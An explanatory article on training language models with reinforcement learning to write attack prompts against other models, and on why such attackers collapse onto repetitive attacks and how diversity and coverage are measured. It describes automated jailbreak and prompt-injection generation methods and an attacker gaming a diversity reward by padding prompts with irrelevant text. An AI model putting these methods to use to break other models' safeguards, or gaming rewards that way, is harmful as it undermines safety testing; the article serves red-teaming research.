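# Entropy bonuses and sampling temperature as remedies for repetitive attacks in reinforcement-learning red teaming

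## How a language model is trained to write attack prompts

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. For a language model, this involves writing prompts that make the model misbehave, for instance by insulting the user or leaking private data. At first, people wrote these prompts by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 such attacks from work at the AI company Anthropic. Writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have also trained language models to do it. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score for it and is then adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Attackers trained this way become effective, but they tend to settle on a few prompts that work and repeat them with small changes. Researchers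 usually respond by making the attackers' output more random.

### Attacker, target and judge

During training, a red-team model, or attacker, writes a prompt, and the target model replies. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, reads the reply and decides whether the target misbehaved. The judge's verdict becomes the attacker's reward. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes.

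*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a typical loop. The attacker, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, receives descriptions of 96 harmful behaviours and writes 16 attacks for each, or 1,536 in total. A smaller target model responds to every attack, and the judge marks each response 1 or 0. This mark is the attacker's only reward. A training step then adjusts the attacker before it writes the next 1,536 attacks. In some experiments the target is also trained on the attacks that beat it, and researchers then call it the defender.

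### How the attacker draws its text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(v | c) = exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

Here c is the text so far, s_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position, and this repeats until the prompt ends.

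The policy, written π, is the probability distribution that results. The probability of a whole prompt x, given the instruction z that the attacker received, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(x | z) = π(x_1 | z) · π(x_2 | z, x_1) · π(x_3 | z, x_1, x_2) · …

A prompt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so moderate changes to each token's probability can greatly change how often the whole prompt appears. A prompt of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, comes up about once in a million draws. If training raises each of those probabilities to 0.9, the same prompt comes up about once in eight draws.

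### The objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective as follows:

maximise over π: E[ R(y) − β · KL(π(· | z) ‖ π_ref(· | z)) ]

E stands for the average over everything random in the loop: the instruction z, which comes from a fixed dataset; the attack x, which the attacker draws from π(· | z); and the reply y, which the target model draws in response to x. R(y) is the judge's score for the reply. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the attacker as it stood before training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from that copy:

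KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(x | z) − log π_ref(x | z) ], with x drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the attacker is a thousand times as likely as the reference model to write a certain prompt, that prompt contributes log 1000, or about 6.9, each time the attacker writes it. β sets how large the penalty is for each unit of divergence. Hong and colleagues use the penalty to keep the attacks close to natural language, since an attacker trained without it may drift into gibberish that scores well.

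### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

The attacker could write far more prompts than anyone could list, so training estimates the average in the objective from samples. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the judge scores the replies, and the algorithm gives each prompt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected. The algorithm then changes the attacker's parameters to raise the log-probability of each token in proportion to the advantage. If an attack did worse than expected, its advantage is negative, and its tokens become less likely in the same context. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this rule, the policy gradient, among the most common estimators in the field. The policy gradient uses nothing from the target or the judge except the score, so it also works on a model whose internals the tester cannot inspect.

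A few lucky successes can push the policy a long way in one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which limits the incentive to do so. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability at the start of the update, and it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε at 0.2, a common value, raising a token from a successful attack beyond 1.2 times its starting probability brings no further gain. The next update starts counting from the new probability, however, so clipping slows a drift towards one prompt without setting any limit on how far it can go.

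PPO also needs an estimate of the expected reward, against which to measure the advantage. It usually gets one from a second network, the value model, which is often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed that network. Its method, GRPO, draws a group of outputs for the same task and compares them with one another:

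A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In red teaming, the group is a set of attacks on one goal. Suppose that 4 of Tava's 16 attacks on a behaviour succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The formula uses only the rewards, so four successful attacks get 1.73 each whether they are four different ideas or the same sentence four times.

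The method is effective at producing successful attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Training raised the attacker's success rate on held-out goals by 55.8 percentage points, to 79.1%.

### The first case: DeepMind's chatbot

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind. They used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, both as the attacker and as the basis for the target chatbot. The attacker wrote questions that could start a conversation, and a smaller classifier labeled the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

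They first prompted Gopher, with no additional training, to continue a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million of these questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using an older policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. They added a KL penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward question. The penalty had weight α in the loss and the reward term had weight 1 − α, so a smaller α constrained the attacker less.

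| Source of the questions | Replies judged offensive | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, untrained | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Gopher, fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

The last column roughly measures variety in wording. At α = 0.4, the attacker did slightly better than the human writers and was somewhat less varied. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3, which cuts the penalty's weight relative to the reward by about a third, tripled the success rate and reduced the share of unique sequences by more than half. At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to ask mostly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see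 it, because that question was effective at drawing offensive answers.

### Why one attack scores as well as a thousand

The objective allows exactly this. Leave out the KL term for a moment, and let r(x) be the average score that prompt x earns over the target's possible replies. What remains of the objective is

Σ_x π(x) · r(x)

Suppose a thousand different prompts always succeed, so that r(x) = 1 for each. An attacker that writes the same one every time scores 1 × 1 = 1, and an attacker that writes each of them a thousandth of the time also scores 1000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the general result that the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on the tied outputs if there are several. How it divides the probability among tied outputs doesn't affect the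 score. If one prompt is even slightly better than the other 999, an attacker that sometimes writes the others scores lower than one that always writes the best.

The KL term changes the comparison, though often by very little. Say that the reference model gives each of the thousand prompts the same small probability. The attacker that repeats one prompt then has a divergence 6.9 higher than the attacker that uses them all, because it has concentrated a thousand times as much probability on one place. With β at 0.005, the weight in Tava's runs, the difference in the objective comes to about 0.035. A prompt that succeeds four percentage points more often than the rest is enough to cancel it. (Tava's GRPO loss also rescales the reward, so this is an indication of size and no more.)

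A larger β protects more variety, but only variety of a particular kind. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under the full objective is

π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

Two prompts with equal rewards thus keep the same relative probability they had in the reference model. If the reference model would very rarely write some kind of attack, the penalty discourages the attacker from writing it, however well it works. Hong and colleagues report that, in practice, raising β makes the attacks more diverse but considerably less successful, because an ordinary language model is not very good at red teaming. They add that neither the reward nor the penalty gives the attacker any reason to look for prompts it has not already written.

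### What repetition costs

A tester wants to know the different ways a model fails, which the attack success rate does not show. The 42.3% rate at DeepMind mostly measures how the chatbot handled one sort of question. Hong and colleagues describe this as a problem of coverage, because an attacker that misses many of the prompts that would trigger bad behaviour has not tested the target thoroughly, whatever its success rate. Repetition also limits repairs. Perez and colleagues suggest using the failures that an attacker finds to block certain phrases, remove offensive passages from the training data, or train the model away from its harmful replies, but ten thousand versions of the same question point to roughly one such repair.

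Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, notes that a defender trained against an attacker that keeps using similar attacks has a smaller range of failures to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues may have seen this effect. Training against their 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the defender's failure rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike the ones in training. They offer the attacker's narrow repertoire as a possible explanation, which seems reasonable, but they did not test it by training a second defender against a more varied attacker.

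Hong and colleagues name two common ways to get more varied text from such a model. The first is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The second is a higher sampling temperature, which divides the token scores by a larger number before the softmax. This brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely tokens come up more often.

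## What it means for a set of attacks to be diverse

Diversity is a property of a set of attacks, unlike success, which a judge can assess for each attack. The attacks in a set may use different words, concern different topics or rely on different methods. Researchers measure each of these differences separately, and the same attacker often scores as diverse on one measure and repetitive on another.

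### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is. For the attacker's next token, given the text so far c, it is

H(c) = − Σ_v π(v | c) · log₂ π(v | c)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. (Training code usually takes natural logarithms, which give nats; one bit is 0.69 nats.) A token that is certain to come next has an entropy of 0 bits, an even choice between two tokens has 1 bit, and an even choice among 1,024 has 10. The three tokens in the earlier softmax example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have 1.20 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely tokens. Token entropy is the average of H(c) over all the positions in the prompts that the attacker writes.

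Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole prompts:

H(X | z) = − Σ_x π(x | z) · log₂ π(x | z)

Here X is a prompt sampled from the attacker and z is the attacker's instruction. There are too many possible prompts to compute sequence entropy exactly, but averaging −log₂ π(x | z) over prompts sampled from the attacker gives an estimate. Since a prompt's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the prompt. If every prompt has 20 tokens and token entropy averages 1.2 bits, sequence entropy is 24 bits, the same as for a uniform choice among about 17 million prompts. With 40 tokens it would be 48 bits, so an attacker can raise its sequence entropy just by writing longer prompts.

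Token entropy is an average, so it doesn't show where in the prompt the randomness lies. Suppose an attacker picks one of 16 opening tokens with equal probability, each leading to a different method, and always finishes a given opening the same way. Over 20 tokens it has 4 bits of entropy, or 0.2 per token. A second attacker always uses the same method but picks randomly between two equally likely synonyms at every position, which gives 1 bit per token, or 20 bits in total. Someone who monitored only entropy would worry about the first attacker, even though it uses 16 methods and the second uses one.

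Both entropies depend only on probabilities, so replacing every prompt with a different text of the same probability would change neither figure. They also describe the policy at one moment and don't account for what it wrote before. As Hong and colleagues point out, a policy can stay random and still keep producing a few effective attacks that it has already tried.

### Variety of wording

To compare the texts themselves, the simplest approach is to count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores a sentence by the share of its n-grams that also appear in a set of reference sentences, with some adjustments for repetition and length. Self-BLEU uses the other sentences in the same set as the references, so a high score means that the sentences repeat one another. Hong and colleagues turn it into a diversity score:

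wording diversity = 1 − average of SelfBLEU(x, n) over all prompts x and over n = 2, 3, 4, 5

Self-BLEU makes large sets look repetitive because each prompt has more others it could match. Hong and colleagues therefore draw 100 subsets of 100 prompts each and average the results.

The other common measure, n-gram distance, works on pairs. If A and B are the sets of three-word runs in two prompts, then

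distance = 1 − (runs in both A and B) / (runs in A or B)

"Write a story about the garden" and "write a poem about the garden" each contain four three-word runs and share only "about the garden". The distance between them is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, although five of the six words are the same. Because such a small change in wording already brings the distance close to its maximum of 1, the measure can increase only slightly for larger differences. In the experiments where Tava traced the causes of narrowing, the average three-word distance between attacks on the same goal began at 0.95 and never moved by more than about 4%, even as most of the attacks came to share the same four opening words.

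Neither measure accounts for meaning, so two prompts that make the same request in different words count as different, and two that differ only by the word "not" count as nearly the same.

### Variety of meaning

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. Writing φ(x) for the vector of prompt x, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

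cos(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / ( ‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖ )

The embedding distance between two prompts is 1 − cos(x, x′), where x and x′ are their embedding vectors. Two prompts with the same vector are at distance 0. The embedding spread of a set is the average distance over all pairs of prompts in the set.

Embedding spread detects convergence that n-gram counts miss. Tava found that in the main experiment, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.211 to 0.109 while the three-word distance stayed flat. But an average over pairs is a poor measure of how many distinct groups the attacks form. If a large set of attacks forms two tight clusters of equal size, 0.4 apart, about half the pairs are at a distance of 0.4 and the rest are near zero, so the average is about 0.2. A set in which every attack is 0.2 from every other also averages 0.2, but it may contain hundreds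 of ideas, while the clustered set may contain only two, repeated hundreds of times.

An encoder also combines everything in the text into a single embedding, so two attacks that fool the target model with the same trick can have embeddings that are far apart because they concern different subjects.

### Variety of strategy

Measuring the variety of strategies requires someone, or some model, to label each attack with the method it uses. If a share p_k of the attacks uses strategy k, the entropy of the labels is

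H(S) = − Σ_k p_k · log₂ p_k

Dividing the entropy by log₂ K, where K is the number of possible labels, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ p_k², is another option and gives the probability that two attacks drawn at random use different strategies. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for AI agents, uses both. The Gini–Simpson index depends mostly on the most common categories, so a few attacks that happen to fall in rare ones can't raise it much. Normalised entropy penalises an attacker that uses only a few of the available categories, even if it spreads its attacks evenly over them. For example, using four out of 16 strategies equally often scores 2/4, or 0.5.

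How diverse a set of attacks appears depends on the list of labels used to sort them. Tava sorts successful attacks into seven broad families, such as role play, hypothetical framing and claims of authority. Two quite different fictional scenarios both count as hypothetical framing, and an attack that combines two techniques gets only one label.

Very fine labels cause the opposite problem. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of language models that carry out simulated break-ins, counts every distinct sequence of phases as a separate strategy. GPT-4o-mini used 98 strategies in 100 runs, while a Claude model's ratio of strategies to runs was only 0.28. But the study warns against comparing the two, partly because their sampling temperatures differed (1.0 against 0.3), which inflates the statistic. When almost any change in the order of phases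 counts as a new strategy, the strategy count starts to behave like sequence entropy.

### Coverage

As a formula, coverage is

coverage = (strategies that work and that the attacker has found) / (strategies that work)

Coverage, the share of working strategies that an attacker has found, differs from diversity because it counts each strategy fully, however rarely the attacker uses it. Suppose that ten strategies work on a target. One attacker writes 100 successful attacks, 91 with its favourite strategy and one with each of the other nine. A second attacker writes 50 attacks with one strategy and 50 with another. The first attacker has higher coverage, but its attacks are less diverse in the sense that two picked at random use different strategies about 17% of the time, compared with 51% for the second attacker.

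| | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of strategies | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Coverage | 100% | 20% |

The second attacker is more diverse by both indices, and it has missed eight of the ten weaknesses.

Coverage also grows with the number of attempts. If q_k is the probability that a single attack uses strategy k and succeeds, the expected coverage after n independent attacks is the average of 1 − (1 − q_k)ⁿ over the K strategies that work. A strategy with q_k = 0.001 has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,536 attacks, the size of one of Tava's training batches. If q_k is one in a million, the chance is 0.15%. The policy's entropy is almost the same in both cases, because even the strategy with q_k = 0.001 contributes only about 0.01 bits.

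Coverage is hard to measure because its denominator, the full set of strategies that work on a given model, is unknown. Researchers instead use a fixed list of categories or a collection of attacks from another source, so they measure only coverage of that list or collection.

### Splitting randomness into strategy and wording

Entropy and strategy are connected by a simple identity. Fix the goal, and assume that each prompt x has exactly one strategy s. The probability of writing x is then the probability of choosing s, multiplied by the probability of choosing that wording for it:

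π(x) = P(s) · π(x | s)

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the attacker's prompts gives

H(X) = H(S) + H(X | S)

An attacker's total randomness is the randomness of its strategy plus the randomness of its wording given that strategy. "Wording" here means every choice that doesn't change the strategy, including the names, setting and length.

One attacker might use a single strategy in 1,024 equally likely wordings, while another uses 16 equally likely strategies with four wordings each.

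| | H(S) | H(X given S) | H(X) | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, 1,024 wordings | 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1 |
| 16 strategies, 4 wordings each | 4 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits | 16 |

The first attacker is more random by 4 bits but covers one sixteenth as many strategies, so ranking the two by their totals, 10 and 6 bits, would put them in the wrong order. The two terms also differ in how large they can get. Sixteen strategies can contribute at most 4 bits, however evenly the attacker uses them, while a 100-token prompt with only half a bit of free choice at each position has 50 bits, nearly all of it from wording.

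The identity holds for any list of strategies, but the list determines how much of the entropy is attributed to strategy and how much to wording. Merging two strategies moves entropy from H(S) to H(X | S), and if every prompt counts as its own strategy, H(S) equals H(X) and H(X | S) is zero. Attacks that combine several techniques also fit the identity, because S can stand for the combination. However, the identity assumes that a given prompt always gets the same label. If its label varies, the labels contain randomness that did not come from the attacker, and the correct equation becomes H(X) = H(S) + H(X | S) − H(S | X). The last term measures the labeler's noise, and leaving it out makes the attacker's strategies look more varied than they are.

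### Attack diversity retention

To follow an attacker through training, Tava uses attack diversity retention, or ADR, which compares the embedding spread of the trained attacker with that of the same attacker before training. Let d_b(u) be the average embedding distance between the attacks written for goal b after u training updates. Then

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter of it. Because the measure compares only attacks on the same goal, giving an attacker more varied goals doesn't raise its score. Tava used eight attacks on each of 26 goals and excluded any that were shorter than 20 characters, had 1,500 characters or more, or opened with a refusal. The measure doesn't capture absolute diversity, so an attacker that was repetitive to begin with can score 1 by staying equally repetitive.

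ADR also depends on prompt length. Among the untrained attacker's prompts, the average distance was between 0.239 and 0.261 for the shortest third of pairs and between 0.196 and 0.208 for the longest third. An attacker that starts writing longer prompts will therefore appear to become less diverse, even if nothing else changes. Tava's attackers wrote longer prompts as they trained, so he also calculated a version of ADR that compares pairs of similar length. This raised the final values by 0.07 to 0.09, which accounts for part of the decline. The correction is rough because the top length band had no upper limit and most of the trained attackers' pairs fell into it.

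The dependence on the encoder is harder to correct. Tava computed all his values with a single encoder. He also used it to label strategies, assigning each attack to the family whose one-sentence description lies nearest to it in the encoder's space. If the encoder does not separate two strategies well, both the labels and the ADR would be distorted, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

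Variety across strategies and variety within a strategy don't always rise together. In one of his runs, Tava found that, under these labels, the mix of strategy families grew more even, with the Gini–Simpson index rising from 0.60 to 0.72, while the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130. ADR combines both kinds of variety in a single number, so it cannot separate them.

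### The Explainability Score

The Explainability Score comes closer to measuring coverage. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page. The paper adapts the score from work on jailbreaks by Dabas and colleagues.

The method first builds a dictionary of the strategies that an attacker has already found. A language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more short explanations of how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An encoder turns the explanations into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix E. The method then looks for a much smaller set of vectors D from which it can rebuild all the explanations:

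minimise over D and Γ: ½ ‖E − DΓ‖² + α · Σ |Γ_kj|

Γ contains the weight of each dictionary entry in each explanation. The second term penalizes using many entries at once, so each explanation combines only a few. A language model then names and describes each entry, and the method merges near-duplicates.

To score a new attack, the same process extracts its explanations and finds the dictionary entries that best rebuild them. A language model then reads the attack and those entries and rates from 1 to 5 how completely the entries explain the attack. He and colleagues rescale this rating to between 0 and 1 and average it over the attack's explanations. A score near 1 means that known strategies account for the attack, and one near 0 means that it does something new.

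If an attacker's latest attacks score high against its own dictionary, it is repeating itself. But if attacks from an outside source score high, the attacker has already found the strategies those attacks use, which suggests good coverage.

The score depends on three models, which write the explanations, embed them and grade, and each can introduce errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the grader against human labels. The outside attacks in their coverage test all came from a single method, so the result measures coverage of that method's strategies. The score also doesn't behave exactly as coverage should. Adding attacks to a collection can't reduce the number of strategies in it, yet for one attacker the score stagnated or drifted down as the collection grew. He and colleagues suggest that frequently repeated strategies may have dominated the dictionary, leaving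 less room for rarer ones.

### Four hard cases

The measures differ most clearly when an attacker changes something other than its strategy. The table shows what their definitions imply, assuming the strategy labels are correct.

| Change to the attacks | Sequence entropy | N-gram distance | Embedding distance | Strategy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many paraphrases of one attack | Rises | Rises | Rises a little | No change |
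| One strategy on many topics | Rises if goals are pooled | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Random irrelevant text added | Rises | Rises | Usually rises | No change |
| Varied attacks that all fail | High | High | High | Can be high |

Real encoders leave some distance between the vectors of paraphrases, though an ideal encoder would give them the same vector. Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95, but notes that rewordings of a single template can fall below that threshold. A low share of near-duplicates is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has several methods.

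Changing the topic has a larger effect. As He and colleagues observe, two injections can share almost no words and still use the same strategy, because email addresses, account numbers and other task details dominate a comparison of the full texts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave their attacker a wide range of goals. The attacks scored well on the usual diversity metrics, but when the researchers looked at them, they found that the model often relied on a small set of tactics, so they built a separate measure of style and tactics. Comparing attacks only within a goal, as ADR does, removes most of the effect of topic, though an attacker can still vary incidental details such as names and settings.

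Irrelevant text also defeats the within-goal comparison. If an attacker puts a different paragraph about the weather or the history of bridges in front of each prompt, the vectors move apart and ADR goes up. According to He and colleagues, a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer did much the same when it was rewarded for low word overlap or for embedding distance. It earned the reward by changing letter case and wording or by adding irrelevant text in front of an unchanged strategy. The Explainability Score should resist this because its explanations leave out whatever plays no part in the attack. He and colleagues give that as the intuition behind the design, and it is plausible, but it depends on whether the language model identifies the padding as irrelevant.

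All the diversity measures except coverage, which is zero by definition when no attack works, can be high for a set of failed attacks. A program that draws 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a sequence entropy of 312 bits, far more than any useful attacker, but almost all of its output is gibberish. Similarly, a carefully labelled set of failed attacks can contain every strategy on the list.

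### Why success has to come into it

Hong and colleagues therefore measure diversity only among attacks whose replies pass a toxicity threshold, and repeat the measurement across the full range of thresholds. This restriction matters even for attackers that often succeed, because their successful attacks can be more alike than their attacks overall. In Tava's experiments, the average distance between successful attacks on a goal was 70% to 93% of the average distance between all valid attacks on it, at every stage of training. ADR includes valid attacks that failed, so it can overstate the variety among the attacks a tester would keep. Its starting point represents useful attacks even less well, because hardly any of the untrained attacker's prompts succeeded.

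When diversity is measured only over successful attacks, a handful of successes can look very diverse. Hong and colleagues found this in one experiment, where ordinary reinforcement learning scored high on embedding diversity but few of its attacks passed the higher thresholds. Readers need to see the success rate next to the diversity score to notice this. Comparisons between methods also need both figures, since either alone would give a misleading picture of what a method is good for. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source framework for red teaming, reports a method with a diversity score of only 0.174 that succeeded in 97.5% of its attacks on GPT-5.2, and a high-diversity method that succeeded in 11.0%. It also helps to state how many successful attacks went into the diversity score.

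Even then, the figures are only as reliable as the judge. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attacks, an attacker that writes 1,000 varied prompts and never succeeds will be credited with about 20 successes, which will be as varied as the rest of its prompts. Some of Hong and colleagues' examples look like errors of this kind. Their classifier gave a 51% probability of toxicity to a reply from Meta's Llama 2 whose main fault was claiming that college football is not a real activity.

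## Why training for success makes attacks alike

The objective doesn't favour variety over repetition, but if that were the only cause, some attackers would stay varied. Attackers tend to narrow because training uses only attacks sampled from the current policy, and the attacks that are already most likely appear most often in those samples.

### How success feeds on itself

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trace this process in models that solve mathematics problems. Their argument also applies to attackers because they assume only GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward.

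Suppose that two kinds of attack always succeed. The attacker uses one of them 20% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and all its other attacks fail. In a group of 16 attacks, the common kind appears 3.2 times on average and the rare kind 1.6 times. Each success has an advantage of about 1.53, so the common kind receives twice as much reinforcement in total. For two kinds with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change after one update is

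E[ Δ log(π₁ / π₂) ] = η · A₊ · G · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size, A₊ is the advantage of a success and G is the group size. With a step size of 0.1, the common kind goes from being twice as likely as the rare kind to about 2.55 times as likely. It then makes up more of the next group, so the gap widens faster.

Eventually the rare kind of attack stops appearing. A kind with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16. When it is missing, it gets no reinforcement, and its probability falls because the softmax shifts probability towards the attacks whose scores have risen. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible. That may be too strong for a red-team model, which uses the same parameters to write attacks for many goals. Such a kind still comes up about 15 times in a batch of 1,536 attacks, and a success on one goal can make that kind more likely on others.

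Training narrows the range of attacks even when they all start out equally likely, since chance alone makes some appear more often than others. Lochab and colleagues showed this with a toy policy that had three correct outputs. GRPO settled on an arbitrary one when all three started out equally likely, and on the initial favorite when one started out more likely than the others.

The same feedback appears in a calculation with no sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

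d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, so of two outcomes with the same positive advantage, the likelier one gains more.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their formula supports this only if some attacks fail. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and nothing changes. The feedback also weakens as failures become rare. When 15 of 16 attacks succeed, for example, each success has an advantage of only 0.26. The effect can still be strong. In their experiments on a grid with four equally rewarding peaks, GRPO put most of its probability on one peak despite an entropy bonus.

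Under this formula, a rare kind of attack can also overtake a common one. An attack that succeeds less often than the attacker's average has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely, however common it is. The attack that the attacker ends up using most therefore depends on both how often it tries each kind and how well each works.

### One group of 16 attacks

The table compares GRPO's advantages in a group with a single success and in a group with eight.

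| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

When only one attack succeeds, it receives all the positive reinforcement. The update makes everything in that text more likely, including an opening phrase or a choice of setting that had nothing to do with why it worked. If eight attacks succeed, the update spreads the reinforcement over all of them, so features they don't share get less of it.

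Groups with a single success matter most early in training, when few attacks work. In Tava's records of three training runs, such groups supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive advantage over the first three updates, and between 2% and 8% over the last three. Diversity kept falling after their contribution became small, so they can't fully explain the decline. A few lucky early successes may still have influenced which attacks became common later.

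### Why similar attacks become more likely together

An attacker rarely writes exactly the same prompt twice, so the feedback has to work on families of similar prompts. It can do so because every prompt's probability depends on the same parameters. When training adjusts them to make prompt x more likely, the probability of another prompt x′ changes too. To a first approximation,

change in log π(x′) ≈ η · A · ( ∇ log π(x) · ∇ log π(x′) )

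where A is the advantage of x, and each gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that most increases that prompt's log-probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing x also reinforces x′. If they point in opposite directions, it makes x′ less likely.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) computed these products for correct solutions to mathematics problems, after another language model had sorted the solutions by method. Pairs that used the same method had substantially larger positive products than pairs that used different methods, whose products were small or negative. Reinforcing one solution therefore tends to make others that use its method more likely and does little for the rest. Reinforcing a successful attack may plausibly make its paraphrases more likely too, but the experiment did not include attacks.

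The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but it does not remove the feedback. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a related bias, in which training with a KL penalty most favours the correct answers that the starting model already favoured. Huang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration when the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

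*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β may even encourage concentration when rewards are pass-or-fail. Ideally, the policy would drop every failure and keep the reference model's relative preferences among the successes, but a real network may be unable to represent that policy. Among the policies it can represent, those that almost never fail may be the ones that repeat a few reliably successful outputs, so a strong push for success would favor repetition. The prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't establish whether a particular value, such as Tava's 0.005, is small enough to have this effect.

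### Tava's three co-training runs

In his first study, Tava tried to reproduce the loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. He used the training loop described earlier, with a Qwen model as the attacker and a Phi model as the defender. Each of the 12 rounds contained two attacker updates and one defender update. The attacker's instructions named a harmful behaviour but suggested no strategy. The attacker's only reward was for success, its sampling temperature was 1.0, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.005.

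Tava repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table gives attack diversity retention (the attacker's embedding spread relative to its spread before training) and the share of 26 test behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded. He measured success against the untrained defender so that changes in the defender would not affect the results.

| | Retention, round 4 | Retention, round 8 | Retention, round 12 | First-attempt success, before and after |
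|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% |
| Run 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% |
| Run 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% |

All three attackers became much more successful and lost between 37% and 39% of their original spread. Before it declined, the spread rose to 141% of its original level after one update in the first run and to 166% after two updates in the second. It first fell below 75% between updates 10 and 12. A tester who checked only the first few updates could have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

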